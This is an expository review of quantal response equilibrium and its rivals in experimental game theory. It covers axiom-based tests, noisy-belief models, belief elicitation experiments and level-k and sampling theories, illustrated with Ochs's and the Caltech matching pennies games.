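Their argument had circulated as a draft since 2003. In a 2005 reply, Goeree and colleagues accepted the proof but argued that such shocks have little to do with quantal response. In both examples above, the worse action receives the larger shock 90% of the time, so the person is biased towards it rather than just imprecise, even though the shocks have a mean of zero. With independent, identically distributed shocks, neither action is more likely to receive the larger one, so the person is always more likely to choose the better action. A weaker condition is also enough, which allows correlated shocks as long as swapping the labels of the actions leaves the shocks' joint distribution unchanged.

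They then dropped the shocks and placed four axioms directly on the response function:

- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- **Responsiveness:** raising one action's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, raises its probability.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than an action with a lower one.

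An equilibrium of response functions that satisfy all four is a regular QRE. Responsiveness produces the own-payoff effect, and monotonicity limits where the equilibrium can be. In Ochs's game with X at 9, Up is better than Down when Column plays Left more than 10% of the time, and Left is better than Right when Row plays Up less than half the time. The limits follow from this:

- Suppose Row plays Up half the time or less. Left is then at least as good as Right, so Column plays Left at least half the time.
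- Up is then worth at least 4.5 and Down at most 0.5, so Row must play Up more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.
- Row therefore plays Up more than half the time. That makes Right better than Left, so Column plays Left less than half the time.
- Row favours Up only if Up is worth more than Down, so Column must play Left more than 10% of the time.

If the two probabilities are the sides of a square, the permitted region is a rectangle with an area of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one fifth of the square. Nash equilibrium and coin tossing are two of its corners. Every point inside is a regular QRE for some pair of response functions, and logit functions with a different precision for each role are enough to reach them all. For other values of X above 1, the share is (X − 1)/(4(X + 1)), which never exceeds a quarter. (Goeree and colleagues get one sixth at X = 9 because the loser in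 their version pays a point.)

The choices of Ochs's players fall inside the rectangle, as do those of the players in Caltech games A, B and C. But data can fall outside such a region, as they did in the last four rounds of Ochs's game with X at 4. Row players chose Up less than half the time in those rounds, though this figure is based on few choices. The data from the game with a safe and a risky action also fall outside, unless we assume that players dislike risk.

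The rectangle is the region permitted when each role can have its own response function. If both roles share one function, the player with more to gain from the better action must also choose it more often, which reduces the permitted share of the square from 20% to about 12% and excludes Game A.

### More actions and more games

Monotonicity excludes more when players have more actions. It requires a player's choice probabilities to follow the same order as the expected payoffs of the actions. K actions can be ordered in K! ways (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1), and each order covers an equal share of the player's mixed strategies. So whatever the other players do, monotonicity allows at most 1/K! of this player's mixed strategies. The same limit applies to the outcomes of the whole game, so at most one half are allowed with two actions, one sixth with three and 1/24 with four.

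*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, builds a theory on this ranking rule alone, without specifying a response function. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) keeps the rule but lets beliefs be wrong. For a game with three players and three actions each, Goeree and Louis put the total permitted share below one sixth. The share for any one combination of the players' rankings is below half a percent, since 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216.

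Adding a second game also makes the test harder to pass. In Goeree and Holt's one-shot game with a prize of 320 cents, a regular QRE requires Up to be chosen more than 50% of the time and Left between 12.5% and 50%. With a prize of 44 cents, it requires Up below 50% and Left between 50% and 91%. Each region covers about a fifth of the possible combinations of frequencies, so a pair of outcomes picked at random would satisfy both conditions less than 4% of the time. The players' choices satisfied both conditions. This test doesn't even assume that people respond to payoffs the same way in both games.

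Adding that assumption to the logit formula makes the test much stricter. Once one game fixes the precision, logit QRE predicts a single point in every other game with a unique equilibrium. Each further game with two actions per player adds two frequencies that could contradict the model, but no new parameter to fit them. In the four Caltech games, for example, no single precision could match all eight frequencies.

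Researchers can also compare games without the logit formula if they assume invariance, meaning that the distribution of shocks doesn't depend on the payoffs. Haile and colleagues show that, under this assumption, if there are two actions and one's expected payoff advantage grows from one game to the next, people can't choose it less often. They also show that if researchers rank three or more actions by how much their expected payoffs rose, the combined probability of the top-ranked actions can't fall.

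The Caltech averages fail this test for Row, who chose Up slightly less often in game C than in game A, although Up's advantage was much larger in game C. The drop is small enough that differences between the groups of students might explain it. Invariance could also be wrong, since people may make larger errors when the sums are larger. Haile and colleagues therefore suggest another test, in which the experimenter removes actions without changing the payoffs. Removing an action should never make a remaining action less popular if the opponents' behaviour stays the same. That condition holds, for example, when a player moves first and the opponent sees the move.

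### Three claims in one model

When a logit QRE fails such a test, the failure could lie in any of three claims:

| Claim | How it could fail while the other two hold |
|---|---|
| Errors have the logit shape | Errors are normally distributed, so the curve is slightly different |
| People choose better actions more often | Not possible alone, since the logit formula implies it |
| Beliefs are correct on average | People follow the logit formula exactly but misjudge their opponents |

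If people don't favour better actions, the logit formula must be wrong too, but their beliefs can still be correct. Someone who knows exactly what the opponent does might lean towards whichever action is at the top of the screen. If the two actions are worth nearly the same and the worse one is at the top, that person will probably choose it more than half the time.

Choice frequencies alone usually can't show whether people respond badly or hold wrong beliefs, because researchers calculate expected payoffs from what the opponents actually did. Friedman and Ward tested the axioms separately by asking players what they expected their opponents to do.

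### A test that needs no shock distribution

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* starts from a simple fact about people who add shocks to expected payoffs and take the highest total. Suppose the expected payoffs change from u to u′, and the choice probabilities from π to π′. A person could ignore the change and make the same choice as before for every set of shocks. On average this would add the sum of π_j(u′_j − u_j) to what the person gets, and choosing afresh must do at least as well. The same holds for the change back from u′ to u. Together, the two statements give

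Σ (π′_j − π_j)(u′_j − u_j) ≥ 0.

On balance, then, probability must move towards the actions whose payoffs rose most. With more than two games, the condition applies to any sequence of games that returns to the first. Each step changes the payoffs, and we can calculate how much the player's expected payoff would change if the choice probabilities stayed the same. Over the whole sequence, these changes can't add up to more than zero. This condition, called cyclic monotonicity, holds for any shock distribution, even one that violates the axioms of regular QRE, as long as the distribution is the same in every game.

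The experiment used 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, and four games in which each player picks card 1, card 2 or a joker. In game 1, Row gets 30 for playing 1 against 2, 2 against 1, or joker against joker, and 10 otherwise. Game 4 differs only in that Row gets 20 for playing 1 against 1. Column's payoffs are the same in all four games, so in Nash equilibrium Row always plays each card a third of the time. The average payoffs here follow from the published choice frequencies:

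| Row's card | Average payoff, game 1 | Chosen, game 1 | Average payoff, game 4 | Chosen, game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 27% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 35% | 19.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 38% | 17.3 | 31% |

Row players showed a large own-payoff effect, choosing card 1 more often when one of its payoffs rose. But Column players also chose card 1 more often in game 4, which made card 2 Row's best choice. Row players' use of card 2 fell the most, even though its value rose the most. The sum in the inequality is about −0.09, when it should be zero or more. Card 2 is still the best choice in game 4 if Row values each payoff at its square root, so moderate risk aversion doesn't explain the choices. Wrong beliefs might explain them, since card 1 would be worth 20 and each of the others 16.7 against a Column player who chose all three cards equally often.

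The full test combines 40 such inequalities, 20 for each role, and weighs each violation against its sampling error. It clearly rejects QRE in the pooled data but doesn't reject it for over half of the individual subjects. The individual results are fairly weak evidence, because each person played a game only 10 or 20 times, and in two of the three sessions people played just two of the four games. Differences between people don't readily explain the pooled rejection. If everyone plays the same games against the same opponents and satisfies the inequalities, their average must satisfy them too. But different people played different games, which may account for some of the violations. The test also assumes that players are risk neutral and that the data come from a single equilibrium.

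### Estimating the errors themselves

Hoelzemann and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank of Canada, also used their 200 matching pennies games to test QRE without assuming risk neutrality. Changing Column's prize while holding Row's fixed alters how often Column plays Left, but not how much Row values each payoff. Up's advantage is then a linear function of the probability of Left, whatever those values are, so Row's choices at different probabilities of Left show the shape of the response curve. Repeating this with another prize for Row should give the same curve. If it doesn't, either the players aren't in a QRE or their errors depend on the payoffs.

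The 100 participants in Vienna made 10,000 choices in each role. QRE fails the test under every specification when fitted to everyone together, but by much less when the errors can take any shape. The test statistic, which would average about 6 if the model were true, falls from 246 with logit errors and risk neutrality to 94 with flexible errors and flexible values for money. Nearly all of that drop comes from making the errors flexible. With so many choices, even small departures from the model lead to rejection. The flexible model is still a good approximation, achieving more than 90% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over coin tossing.

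The estimated errors also conflict with monotonicity. Participants behaved as if the action at the top of the screen were worth about three euros more than it was, roughly 6% of the largest prize. Regular QRE requires two equally good actions to be equally popular, but with this bias participants would choose the top one more often. The flexible model allows for the bias, so it can pass tests that a regular QRE would fail.

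Hoelzemann and colleagues also tested whether each participant gave quantal responses to the opponents' actual choices. With logit errors and risk neutrality, they rejected this for 70% of participants. Relaxing either assumption lowered the figure to about 50%, and relaxing both lowered it to 30%. Some of those rejections are false alarms, because in simulations with 200 choices, the test rejected 8–13% of players who did give quantal responses, instead of the intended 5%. It also rejected at least 94% of simulated players who responded to wrong beliefs about their opponents, so the participants who passed probably didn't misjudge their opponents as badly as those simulated players did.

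## Are the errors in people's choices or in their beliefs?

When X is 4 in Ochs's game, Row players choose Down 44% of the time, although Up earns more than twice as much. They may know roughly how Column plays but misjudge what each action is worth. Or they may respond perfectly to a wrong belief about how Column plays, since Down is better for anyone who expects Column to play Left less than 20% of the time. QRE attributes all the noise to choices and assumes that beliefs are correct on average.

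### Best responses to scattered beliefs

Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, turned this around. In a noisy belief equilibrium, a player draws a belief about the opponent at random and then takes the best response to it, without error. Beliefs might scatter because people have seen only small samples of play, or because a population contains people with different hunches. For games with two actions each, four axioms restrict the scatter:

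- **Full support:** if the opponent mixes, any belief between zero and one can occur. If the opponent always plays the same action, the player knows it.
- **Continuity:** the distribution of beliefs changes smoothly with the opponent's behaviour.
- **Belief-responsiveness:** when the opponent plays an action more often, the whole distribution of beliefs shifts towards that action.
- **Unbiasedness:** a belief is as likely to be too high as too low, so the median belief is correct.

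In the game with prize X, Row's best response is Up whenever Row believes the probability of Left is above 1/(X + 1). The frequency of Up is therefore the share of Row's beliefs above that threshold. Suppose X is 4, so the threshold is 20%, and Column plays Left 35% of the time. Half of Row's beliefs are above 35% and some are between 20% and 35%, so Row plays Up more than half the time. Raising X to 9 lowers the threshold to 10%, so more beliefs are above it and Row plays Up more often.

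Column then plays Left less often, because the probability of Up is above one half in more of Column's beliefs. This can't cancel the rise in Up, for the same reason as in QRE. So players who never make a mistake in choosing also show an own-payoff effect.

Friedman gives a version with a formula. Row takes the true odds of Left, q/(1 − q), and multiplies them by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ (tau). Up is the best response when the result is above 1/X, which gives

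probability of Up = Φ([ln X + ln(q/(1 − q))]/τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the same way, Column plays Left with probability Φ(−ln(p/(1 − p))/τ), where p is the probability of Up. As τ approaches zero, the solution approaches Nash equilibrium.

Friedman proved that in any one matching pennies game, noisy belief equilibrium and regular QRE permit exactly the same outcomes. With X at 4, both permit the same 15% of the square of possible frequencies. If Column plays Left exactly as often as makes Row indifferent, Row plays Up half the time in both models. In regular QRE this is because equally good actions are equally popular, and with noisy beliefs it is because half of the beliefs fall on each side of the threshold. If Column plays Left more often than that, both models have Row play Up more than half the time. (Requiring the mean belief to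 be correct as well as the median would shrink the region to less than 10%.)

Playing several games with different values of X doesn't help separate the models either. Friedman and Ward show that if one model can fit the choices from any number of such games, so can the other.

### Multiplying the payoffs

The models do make different predictions when payoffs change scale. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by four, or adding ten to each, never changes which action is best against a given belief, so noisy belief equilibrium predicts no change in behaviour.

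In a regular QRE, adding a constant to all payoffs or multiplying them all by the same number must affect players' choices. If only the gap between two payoffs matters, as in the logit formula, multiplying by four has the same effect as raising the better action's payoff. If only the ratio matters, as in Luce's rule, adding a positive constant makes players choose the better action less often. Friedman also proved that if adding a constant doesn't change the choice probabilities and multiplying barely changes them, then payoff differences must barely affect them either. A response function with these properties can't explain the own-payoff effect.

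McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber designed the four Caltech games to vary the stakes, so the games are a natural test of the two explanations. Friedman compared games A, B and C, which differ only in scale, and found no significant difference in either role's choices. Across the four games, the best-fitting precision in logit QRE ranged from 0.76 to 7.30, while τ in the noisy-beliefs model ranged only from 1.34 to 1.75. In *Stochastic Equilibria*, Friedman also used the estimate from each game to predict the other three, and noisy beliefs did better than logit QRE in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

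With one parameter for all four games, the log-likelihood is about −6090 for noisy beliefs and −6285 for logit QRE . But the better score hides a weakness. These are the predictions of Friedman's formula at his pooled estimate, τ = 1.47:

| Game | Up, observed | Up, noisy beliefs | Left, observed | Left, noisy beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 75% | 24% | 23% |
| B | 63% | 75% | 24% | 23% |
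| C | 59% | 75% | 26% | 23% |
| D | 55% | 67% | 33% | 32% |

The noisy-belief model predicts Column's choices almost exactly but overpredicts how often Row plays Up by at least 11 percentage points in every game. It predicts that Up falls by 8 points from game A to game D, close to the observed 9, but its predicted levels of Up are further from the data than logit QRE's. Replacing noisy choices with noisy beliefs therefore fixes the problem with payoff size but not the exaggerated preference for Up. Adding risk aversion to logit QRE improves its fit much more than noisy beliefs do, to −5927. Friedman reports that noisy beliefs still fit better when both models include risk aversion, though by a much smaller margin.

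Noise in beliefs also can't explain mistakes by people whose best choice doesn't depend on their beliefs. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every belief, so a model with noise only in beliefs predicts that everyone defects, yet Cooper's subjects sometimes cooperated. Friedman accounts for this by letting players sometimes choose at random, whatever the payoffs.

Errors in beliefs aren't enough to explain the results of a game in Goeree and Holt's 2001 collection. The first player can stop the game or let the second player choose between earning 70 and punishing the first player. When Goeree and Holt raised the second player's payoff from punishing from 10 to 68, more second players punished and more first players stopped. The second player moves last and has nothing to guess, so the increase in punishing looks like noise in choices that depends on what a mistake costs.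 Friedman acknowledges that his model with random choices predicts no change.

### Asking people what they expect

Choices alone can hardly separate noise in people's choices from noise in their beliefs, so Friedman and Ward also asked people for their beliefs. They recruited 164 students at Columbia and Barnard, each of whom played as either Row or Column throughout. Row earned X points if the pair played Up and Left, and 20 if they played Down and Right. Column earned 20 points for either of the other two combinations. X took the values 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning $10.

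In the first stage, everyone played 20 rounds against random opponents, and these rounds included each X game twice. In the second stage, 110 of the students (54 in Row's role and 56 in Column's) played 40 more rounds, which included each X game five times. In each round they stated the probability that a randomly selected first-stage opponent had chosen a particular action, and then played against a recorded first-stage choice. The payment for beliefs made it best to answer honestly, whatever a person's attitude to risk. The other 54 students played a second stage without being asked about their beliefs.

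The same game never appeared twice within three rounds, and nobody learned any results until the end, so people had no new information between answers. Even so, the highest of a person's five answers about the same game was on average 25 points above the lowest for Row players and 21 points for Column players. Average answers showed no trend over time.

The own-payoff effect was uneven. In the first stage, Row players chose Up significantly less often when X was 1 than when it was 80, but about equally often when it was 10 and when it was 80. The frequencies with X at 40 fell outside the region consistent with regular QRE and noisy belief equilibrium.

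The stated beliefs made it possible to test the main axioms of both models one at a time:

| Axiom | Column players | Row players |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness of choices to beliefs | not rejected | not rejected |
| Monotonicity (the better action, given the belief, is more popular) | not rejected | not rejected if large prizes count for less than their size |
| Belief-responsiveness | not rejected | not rejected |
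| Unbiasedness of beliefs | rejected in all six games | not rejected |

For Column players, each one-point increase in belief was associated with a change of 0.4 to 1 percentage points in the probability of an action. The pattern held even for beliefs at least 30 points away from indifference, where the best response doesn't change. People who always took the best response to their stated beliefs would not show this pattern, so it is evidence of noise in choices. The evidence isn't conclusive, because stated beliefs may be imprecise. Someone who reports 95% is less likely than someone who reports 80% to have a true belief below one half.

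When X was 80, Row players should have favoured Up once they thought the probability of Left was above 20%, but they did so only above about 35%. Friedman and Ward attribute this to a curved utility function, and one curvature parameter removes the apparent violations in all six games. To be indifferent at 35%, a player must value a prize four times as large only 1.9 times as much, which corresponds to a risk-aversion parameter r of about 0.55. Estimates from choices in earlier experiments were somewhat lower, at 0.42 to 0.44. So people seem to undervalue the big prize even given their beliefs, and wrong beliefs about Column can't fully explain why Row chooses Up less often than the models predict. The payoffs were chances of a fixed prize, as in Ochs's experiment, so it is unclear why ordinary risk aversion would have this effect.

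Unbiasedness was the only assumption that clearly failed. Row players' beliefs about Column were close to the truth, but Column players expected Row's own payoffs to affect Row's choices much more than they did. Regular QRE and noisy belief equilibrium both rule out such a bias.

Friedman and Ward think the roles differ because one payoff, X, stands out. Both players first notice X and what it means for Row. Column can stop there and respond, but Row has to go on and consider how Column will respond. In line with this, Row players took longer to state their beliefs in all six games. They also showed more strategic sophistication in a few other games where everybody played both roles. Because chance decided who was Row, the role itself must have caused the difference. In the 2025 version of the study, Friedman and Ward still attribute both the beliefs and their noise to how much payoffs stand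 out.

### How much each kind of noise explains

To compare the two kinds of noise, Friedman and Ward removed one at a time from each person's data. To remove noise in beliefs, they replaced the person's five answers about a game with the median answer and predicted choices with a noisy response fitted to that person. To remove noise in choices, they kept all five answers and assumed that the person always took the best response. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1:

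| What remains | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in choices only | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Noise in beliefs only | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Coin tossing | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Four Column players almost always chose the worse action given their stated beliefs, and may have been confused. Without them, the prediction errors for Column players are 0.10 with noise only in choices and 0.09 with noise only in beliefs. Friedman and Ward conclude that the two kinds of noise are equally important. For Column players, the comparison slightly favours noise in choices, because that prediction uses a parameter fitted to each person, while the prediction with noise only in beliefs assumes best responses and has no fitted parameter.

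This exercise measures how well each kind of noise accounts for individual choice frequencies, not what share of the own-payoff effect each one produces. It also isn't a test of QRE, because it keeps each person's typical belief, right or wrong, and QRE requires correct beliefs. The 2019 version of the study came closer to such a test, because Friedman and Ward removed belief noise by replacing each person's stated beliefs with their opponents' true choice frequencies instead of the person's own median answer. Noise in choices then accounted better for the choices of Row players, while noise in beliefs accounted better for those of Column players. This fits the later finding that Column players were the ones with biased beliefs.

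A model with both kinds of noise would be hard to contradict with data on choices. With X at 80, it would permit 51% of all possible outcomes, compared with 15% for either kind of noise alone. Testing such a model properly therefore requires data on stated beliefs.

### Dropping correct beliefs

M equilibrium, by Goeree and Louis, makes weaker demands on beliefs. It has two conditions:

- A player's choice frequencies rank the actions in the same order as their expected payoffs, given what the player believes.
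- Those beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' real behaviour does.

Beliefs may therefore be wrong and differ from person to person, as long as the errors don't change which actions look better. In Ochs's game with X at 4, Row must play Up more than half the time and Column must play Left between 20% and 50% of the time. But Row may expect Left with any probability above 20%, and Column may expect Up with any probability above 50%. A Column player who expects Up 95% of the time when Row actually plays it 60% of the time fits this model, but not QRE.

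M equilibrium places the same limits on choices as regular QRE with freely chosen response functions. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, describe the union of all regular QRE as an M equilibrium choice set. If beliefs rank the actions in their true order, then choices that follow the beliefs' order also follow the true order, and some regular response function will produce them with correct beliefs. Conversely, every regular QRE satisfies both conditions of M equilibrium. Assuming correct beliefs therefore rules out no additional choices unless one also fixes the response function.

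Goeree and Louis tested this with five versions of an asymmetric matching pennies game. The predictions of Nash equilibrium and several forms of QRE were the same for every version. Adding the same amount to both of Row's payoffs against Left, for example, changes neither Row's best responses nor the difference in payoff between Up and Down. Yet both choices and stated beliefs differed significantly between the versions, and beliefs didn't match choices in any of them.

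These results also count against noisy belief equilibrium. For a given distribution of beliefs, its prediction in matching pennies depends only on the Nash probabilities, so it too should have been the same in all five versions of the game. The data agreed well with M equilibrium, but that theory permits the same region of outcomes in all five versions, so it does not explain the differences between them.

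Gui and Taşkesen note in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* that such regions may be too permissive for some uses. Goeree and García-Pola try to narrow them with S equilibrium, which requires only that players choose the best action given their beliefs most often, and that those beliefs imply the same best action as real behaviour does. A parameter for the game's complexity sets the size of the permitted region. In their experiments, regions covering 5% of the possible outcomes contained 58% of the observed choices, and 78% of stated beliefs implied the correct best action.

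### A good fit with the wrong beliefs

One of their games shows how logit QRE can fit choices perfectly while being wrong about beliefs. Two players choose between R, B and Y. The table gives a player's own payoffs, followed by average choices and average stated beliefs:

| Own action | Against R | Against B | Against Y | Chosen | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 120 | 10 | 7% | 13% |
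| B | 10 | 100 | 240 | 71% | 53% |
| Y | 10 | 110 | 120 | 22% | 34% |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose R, which hardly anyone did. Against the actual choices, B earned 124 on average, Y earned 105 and R earned 88. Logit responses to those payoffs at a precision of about 0.063 reproduce all three choice frequencies. But people expected B to be chosen much less often than it was. Given the average stated beliefs, the expected payoffs were 136 for B, 100 for Y and 68 for R, and logit responses to those payoffs at a precision of about 0.034 reproduce the same frequencies just as well. A researcher with data on choices alone would see an excellent fit and estimate a precision almost twice as high as the one that fits the stated beliefs.

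In another of their games, no regular QRE can fit even the choices:

| Own action | Against R | Against B | Against Y | Chosen | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

The argument has three steps:

- Suppose players choose B most often and their beliefs are correct. Y then earns more than R, so players choose Y more often than R.
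- When Y is more common than R, Y also earns more than B.
- Players must then choose Y more often than B, which contradicts the assumption.

B is the best response to the average stated beliefs, so players' wrong beliefs can reconcile B's popularity with S equilibrium. But at those beliefs, B's expected payoff is only 0.4 points higher than Y's. That is far too little to explain why 88% chose B and 6% chose Y, so something else must also have made B attractive.

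### Can researchers trust stated beliefs?

All of this evidence assumes that people can report what they think and that asking them doesn't change it. The second assumption failed for Friedman and Ward's Row players. After they started stating beliefs, they chose Up less often when X was large and Down less often when X was small. Asking about beliefs weakened the own-payoff effect. The students who weren't asked showed no such change between the stages, so practice isn't the cause. Column players, who had less to work out, hardly changed their choices.

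Row players' stated beliefs may therefore differ from the ones behind their first-stage choices, so their apparent lack of bias is less certain. The comparison of the two kinds of noise also uses choices that the questions about beliefs had already changed. The bias among Column players is more certain, because their own play didn't change and they were describing choices that Row players made in the first stage, before anyone was asked about beliefs.

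The reported beliefs are also imprecise. Row players took the best response to their stated beliefs only 64% of the time (assuming linear utility), and Column players did so 85% of the time. Wolff and Folli (2024) point out that such rates vary a lot between studies and seem too low even if people make ordinary errors 5–10% of the time. Either people often act against their beliefs, or the reports miss some of what they believe.

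Friedman and Ward give two arguments that misreporting can't explain their main results. One is that when a person's reported belief about a game varied, the variation predicted the person's next choice well. It would not have done so if the person's true belief had never changed. This argument is weaker if people choose an action partly to match the number they have just typed.

The argument about bias assumes only that a report is as likely to be above a person's true belief as below it. If the median true belief about Up were correct, half of the true beliefs would be above the real frequency and half below. All of the reports from the first group could be too high, but at most half of those from the second group could be, so no more than three quarters of all reports could be too high. With X at 80, far more than three quarters of Column players' reports were too high.

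## How well does the model predict compared with its rivals?

Column players in Friedman and Ward's experiment overestimated how much Row's prize would affect Row's choices. QRE rules out this bias because it assumes that players' beliefs are correct, but people who think only a step or two ahead could easily have it. A Column player who thinks Row simply goes for the bigger prize will expect Up nearly every time. Some rival theories assume limited reasoning like this, and others assume that players use past experience in simple ways. The theories suit different data, because correct beliefs are a reasonable assumption about people who have played a game a hundred times but much less so about people seeing it for the first time.

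### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player thinks that everyone else is at level 0 and plays the best response to that, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. In Goeree and Holt's one-shot game with a prize of 320 cents, the levels choose as follows:

| Level | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coin toss | coin toss |
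| 1 | Up | coin toss (Left and Right look equally good) |
| 2 | Up | Right |
| 3 | Down | Right |

When the prize is 44 cents, Up and Down change places, and so do Left and Right. Suppose 36% of people are at level 1, 58% at level 2 and 6% at level 3:

| Prize | Up, observed | Up, level-k | Left, observed | Left, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 96% | 94% | 16% | 18% |
| 44 | 8% | 6% | 80% | 82% |

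These shares come from fitting the same two games, and 25 people in each role are too few to estimate them precisely. But the fit is far closer than that of logit QRE, which predicts 79% and 35% for Up.

The same mix predicts poorly in repeated play. In Ochs's games it predicts Up 94% of the time for any X above 1, whereas Beggs reports 54–60%. The model does not include learning from experience.

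Cognitive hierarchy models, which Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2004, change one assumption by having players think that others are spread over all the lower levels, rather than all exactly one level below.

Quantal level-k models replace the best responses with noisy ones, which brings them close to QRE. In the back-and-forth calculation for Ochs's game with X at 4 and a precision of 1, Row players at levels 1 and 2 choose Up 82% of the time, those at levels 3 and 4 choose it 68% of the time, and higher levels approach the logit QRE of 72%. So when the steps converge, a logit QRE describes quantal level-k players who reason without limit. Goeree and Holt's model of noisy introspection, also from 2004, makes each further step noisier because it gets harder to guess what others think about what others think.

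Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, connected QRE and cognitive hierarchy models by letting precision differ from person to person. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows how precision is distributed. If everyone has the same precision, this is ordinary logit QRE. In truncated QRE, people underestimate how precise others are.

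Cognitive hierarchy is a special case of truncated QRE. Suppose precision comes in steps of 0, γ, 2γ and so on, and each person believes all others are on lower steps, in their true proportions. People on step 0 choose at random. As γ grows without limit, everyone above step 0 plays the best response to a mix of the lower steps, which is what cognitive hierarchy assumes. In experiments designed to distinguish between the versions, Rogers and colleagues found that choices were noisy and responded to payoffs. In some games they also found that people differed in precision and underestimated the precision of others.

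### Learning from past rounds

In an action-sampling equilibrium, players remember a few of their opponents' past choices and play the best response to that sample. This model is closely related to noisy belief equilibrium. Suppose players in Ochs's game with X at 4 remember seven choices. Up is then the best response for Row if at least two of the seven were Left, and Left is the best response for Column if at most three of the seven were Up. In equilibrium, Row chooses Up 61% of the time and Column chooses Left 27% of the time. Oddly, with samples of seven, the equilibrium is the same for every X between 2.5 and 6.

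Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed payoff-sampling equilibrium in 1998. In this model, players try each of their own actions a few times and pick the one that earned the most.

Impulse balance equilibrium is based on regret. After each round, players look at what their other action would have paid. If it would have paid more, they feel a pull towards it in proportion to the difference, and in equilibrium the pulls in the two directions balance. In Ochs's game, Row feels a pull of X towards Up after playing Down against Left, and a pull of 1 towards Down after playing Up against Right. With p for the probability of Up and q for the probability of Left, the conditions are:

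- For Row, (1 − p)qX = p(1 − q).
- For Column, pq = (1 − p)(1 − q).

The solution is p/(1 − p) = √X and q/(1 − q) = 1/√X, with no parameter to fit. The theory also counts losses double when a player gets less than they could have guaranteed, but in this game nobody can guarantee more than zero.

| | Up, X = 4 | Left, X = 4 | Up, X = 9 | Left, X = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 54% | 34% | 60% | 26% |
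| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Action sampling, seven choices | 61% | 27% | 68% | 15% |
| Impulse balance | 67% | 33% | 75% | 25% |

Both rivals produce an own-payoff effect, and both overpredict how often Row plays Up. The fitted logit QRE does too, predicting 62% and 65%. Impulse balance predicts Column's choices almost exactly. In Caltech games A, B and C, it also predicts 25% for Left whatever the stakes, and Column players chose Left 24–26% of the time. But it predicts 75% for Up in those games, well above the 59–64% of the time that Row players chose it.

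### Twelve games over 200 rounds

*Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared QRE with Nash equilibrium, impulse balance and both kinds of sampling. It used twelve games in which each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed. Twelve separate groups played each of the six constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and six groups played each of the other six. Each group had four Row players and four Column players, who kept their roles and met random opponents for 200 rounds. With 864 people, this was a much larger test of experienced play than the Ochs and Caltech experiments.

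QRE came fourth of the five theories, ahead of only Nash equilibrium, but this ranking depended partly on calculation errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected the errors and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst, while the other four theories fit about equally well. They also used older experiments to check how much of impulse balance's fit comes from counting losses double. When they added loss aversion to QRE and the sampling theories, those theories did better than impulse balance.

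Selten, Chmura and Goerg replied to that comment in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2 X 2 games*. They accepted that it had corrected errors, but not that the four theories predicted equally well. They concluded that both sampling theories still do better than QRE and that impulse balance does at least as well as QRE. None of their comparisons between QRE and these three theories favoured QRE. Impulse balance did better than the sampling theories in non-constant-sum games and worse in constant-sum games.

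Both sides of the exchange found that QRE predicts experienced play much better than Nash equilibrium, but neither found that it predicts better than the original versions of its three rivals. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) later refitted logit QRE with a separate precision for each of the twelve games. They measured misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log-likelihood a model loses per observation compared with a perfect fit. The average was 0.085 for Nash equilibrium and only 0.009 for logit QRE. For frequencies near one half, 0.009 amounts to missing each role's frequency by about five percentage points.

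The remaining error varies across the twelve games, which form six pairs, each with one constant-sum game and one non-constant-sum game. Both games in a pair have the same differences between the payoffs of a player's own actions, so logit QRE predicts the same behaviour in both at any given precision. Yet it fits the constant-sum game better in five of the six pairs, and its average misfit is about 0.005 in the constant-sum games and 0.014 in the non-constant-sum games. Some of this gap may be chance, because fewer groups played the non-constant-sum games. The gap would also be consistent with the evidence from stag hunts that people react to more than payoff differences.

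Zhao and colleagues drop the assumption that the two players choose independently. Their theory builds on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by disobeying. In a correlated QRE, a player may gain by disobeying, up to a limit, and the theory selects the most random pattern of outcomes within those limits.

Its average misfit is 0.004, less than half that of logit QRE. However, it has four adjustable limits in these games, one per action, and three numbers can fully describe the frequencies of four outcomes. A fairer comparison uses a single limit for everyone. The misfit is then 0.007, and logit QRE does better in five of the twelve games. The players also had no mediator and met random opponents, so it is hard to say what the limits would represent.

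### First-time play in thousands of games

People who play two hundred rounds have a good chance to form correct beliefs, so first-time play is a harder test for an equilibrium model. Predicting play in games that were not used to fit the model is also harder than fitting the same games. In 2017, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown used ten earlier data sets to test how well models predict first-time play in games left out of the fitting. They found that quantal level-k predicted better than QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and noisy introspection.

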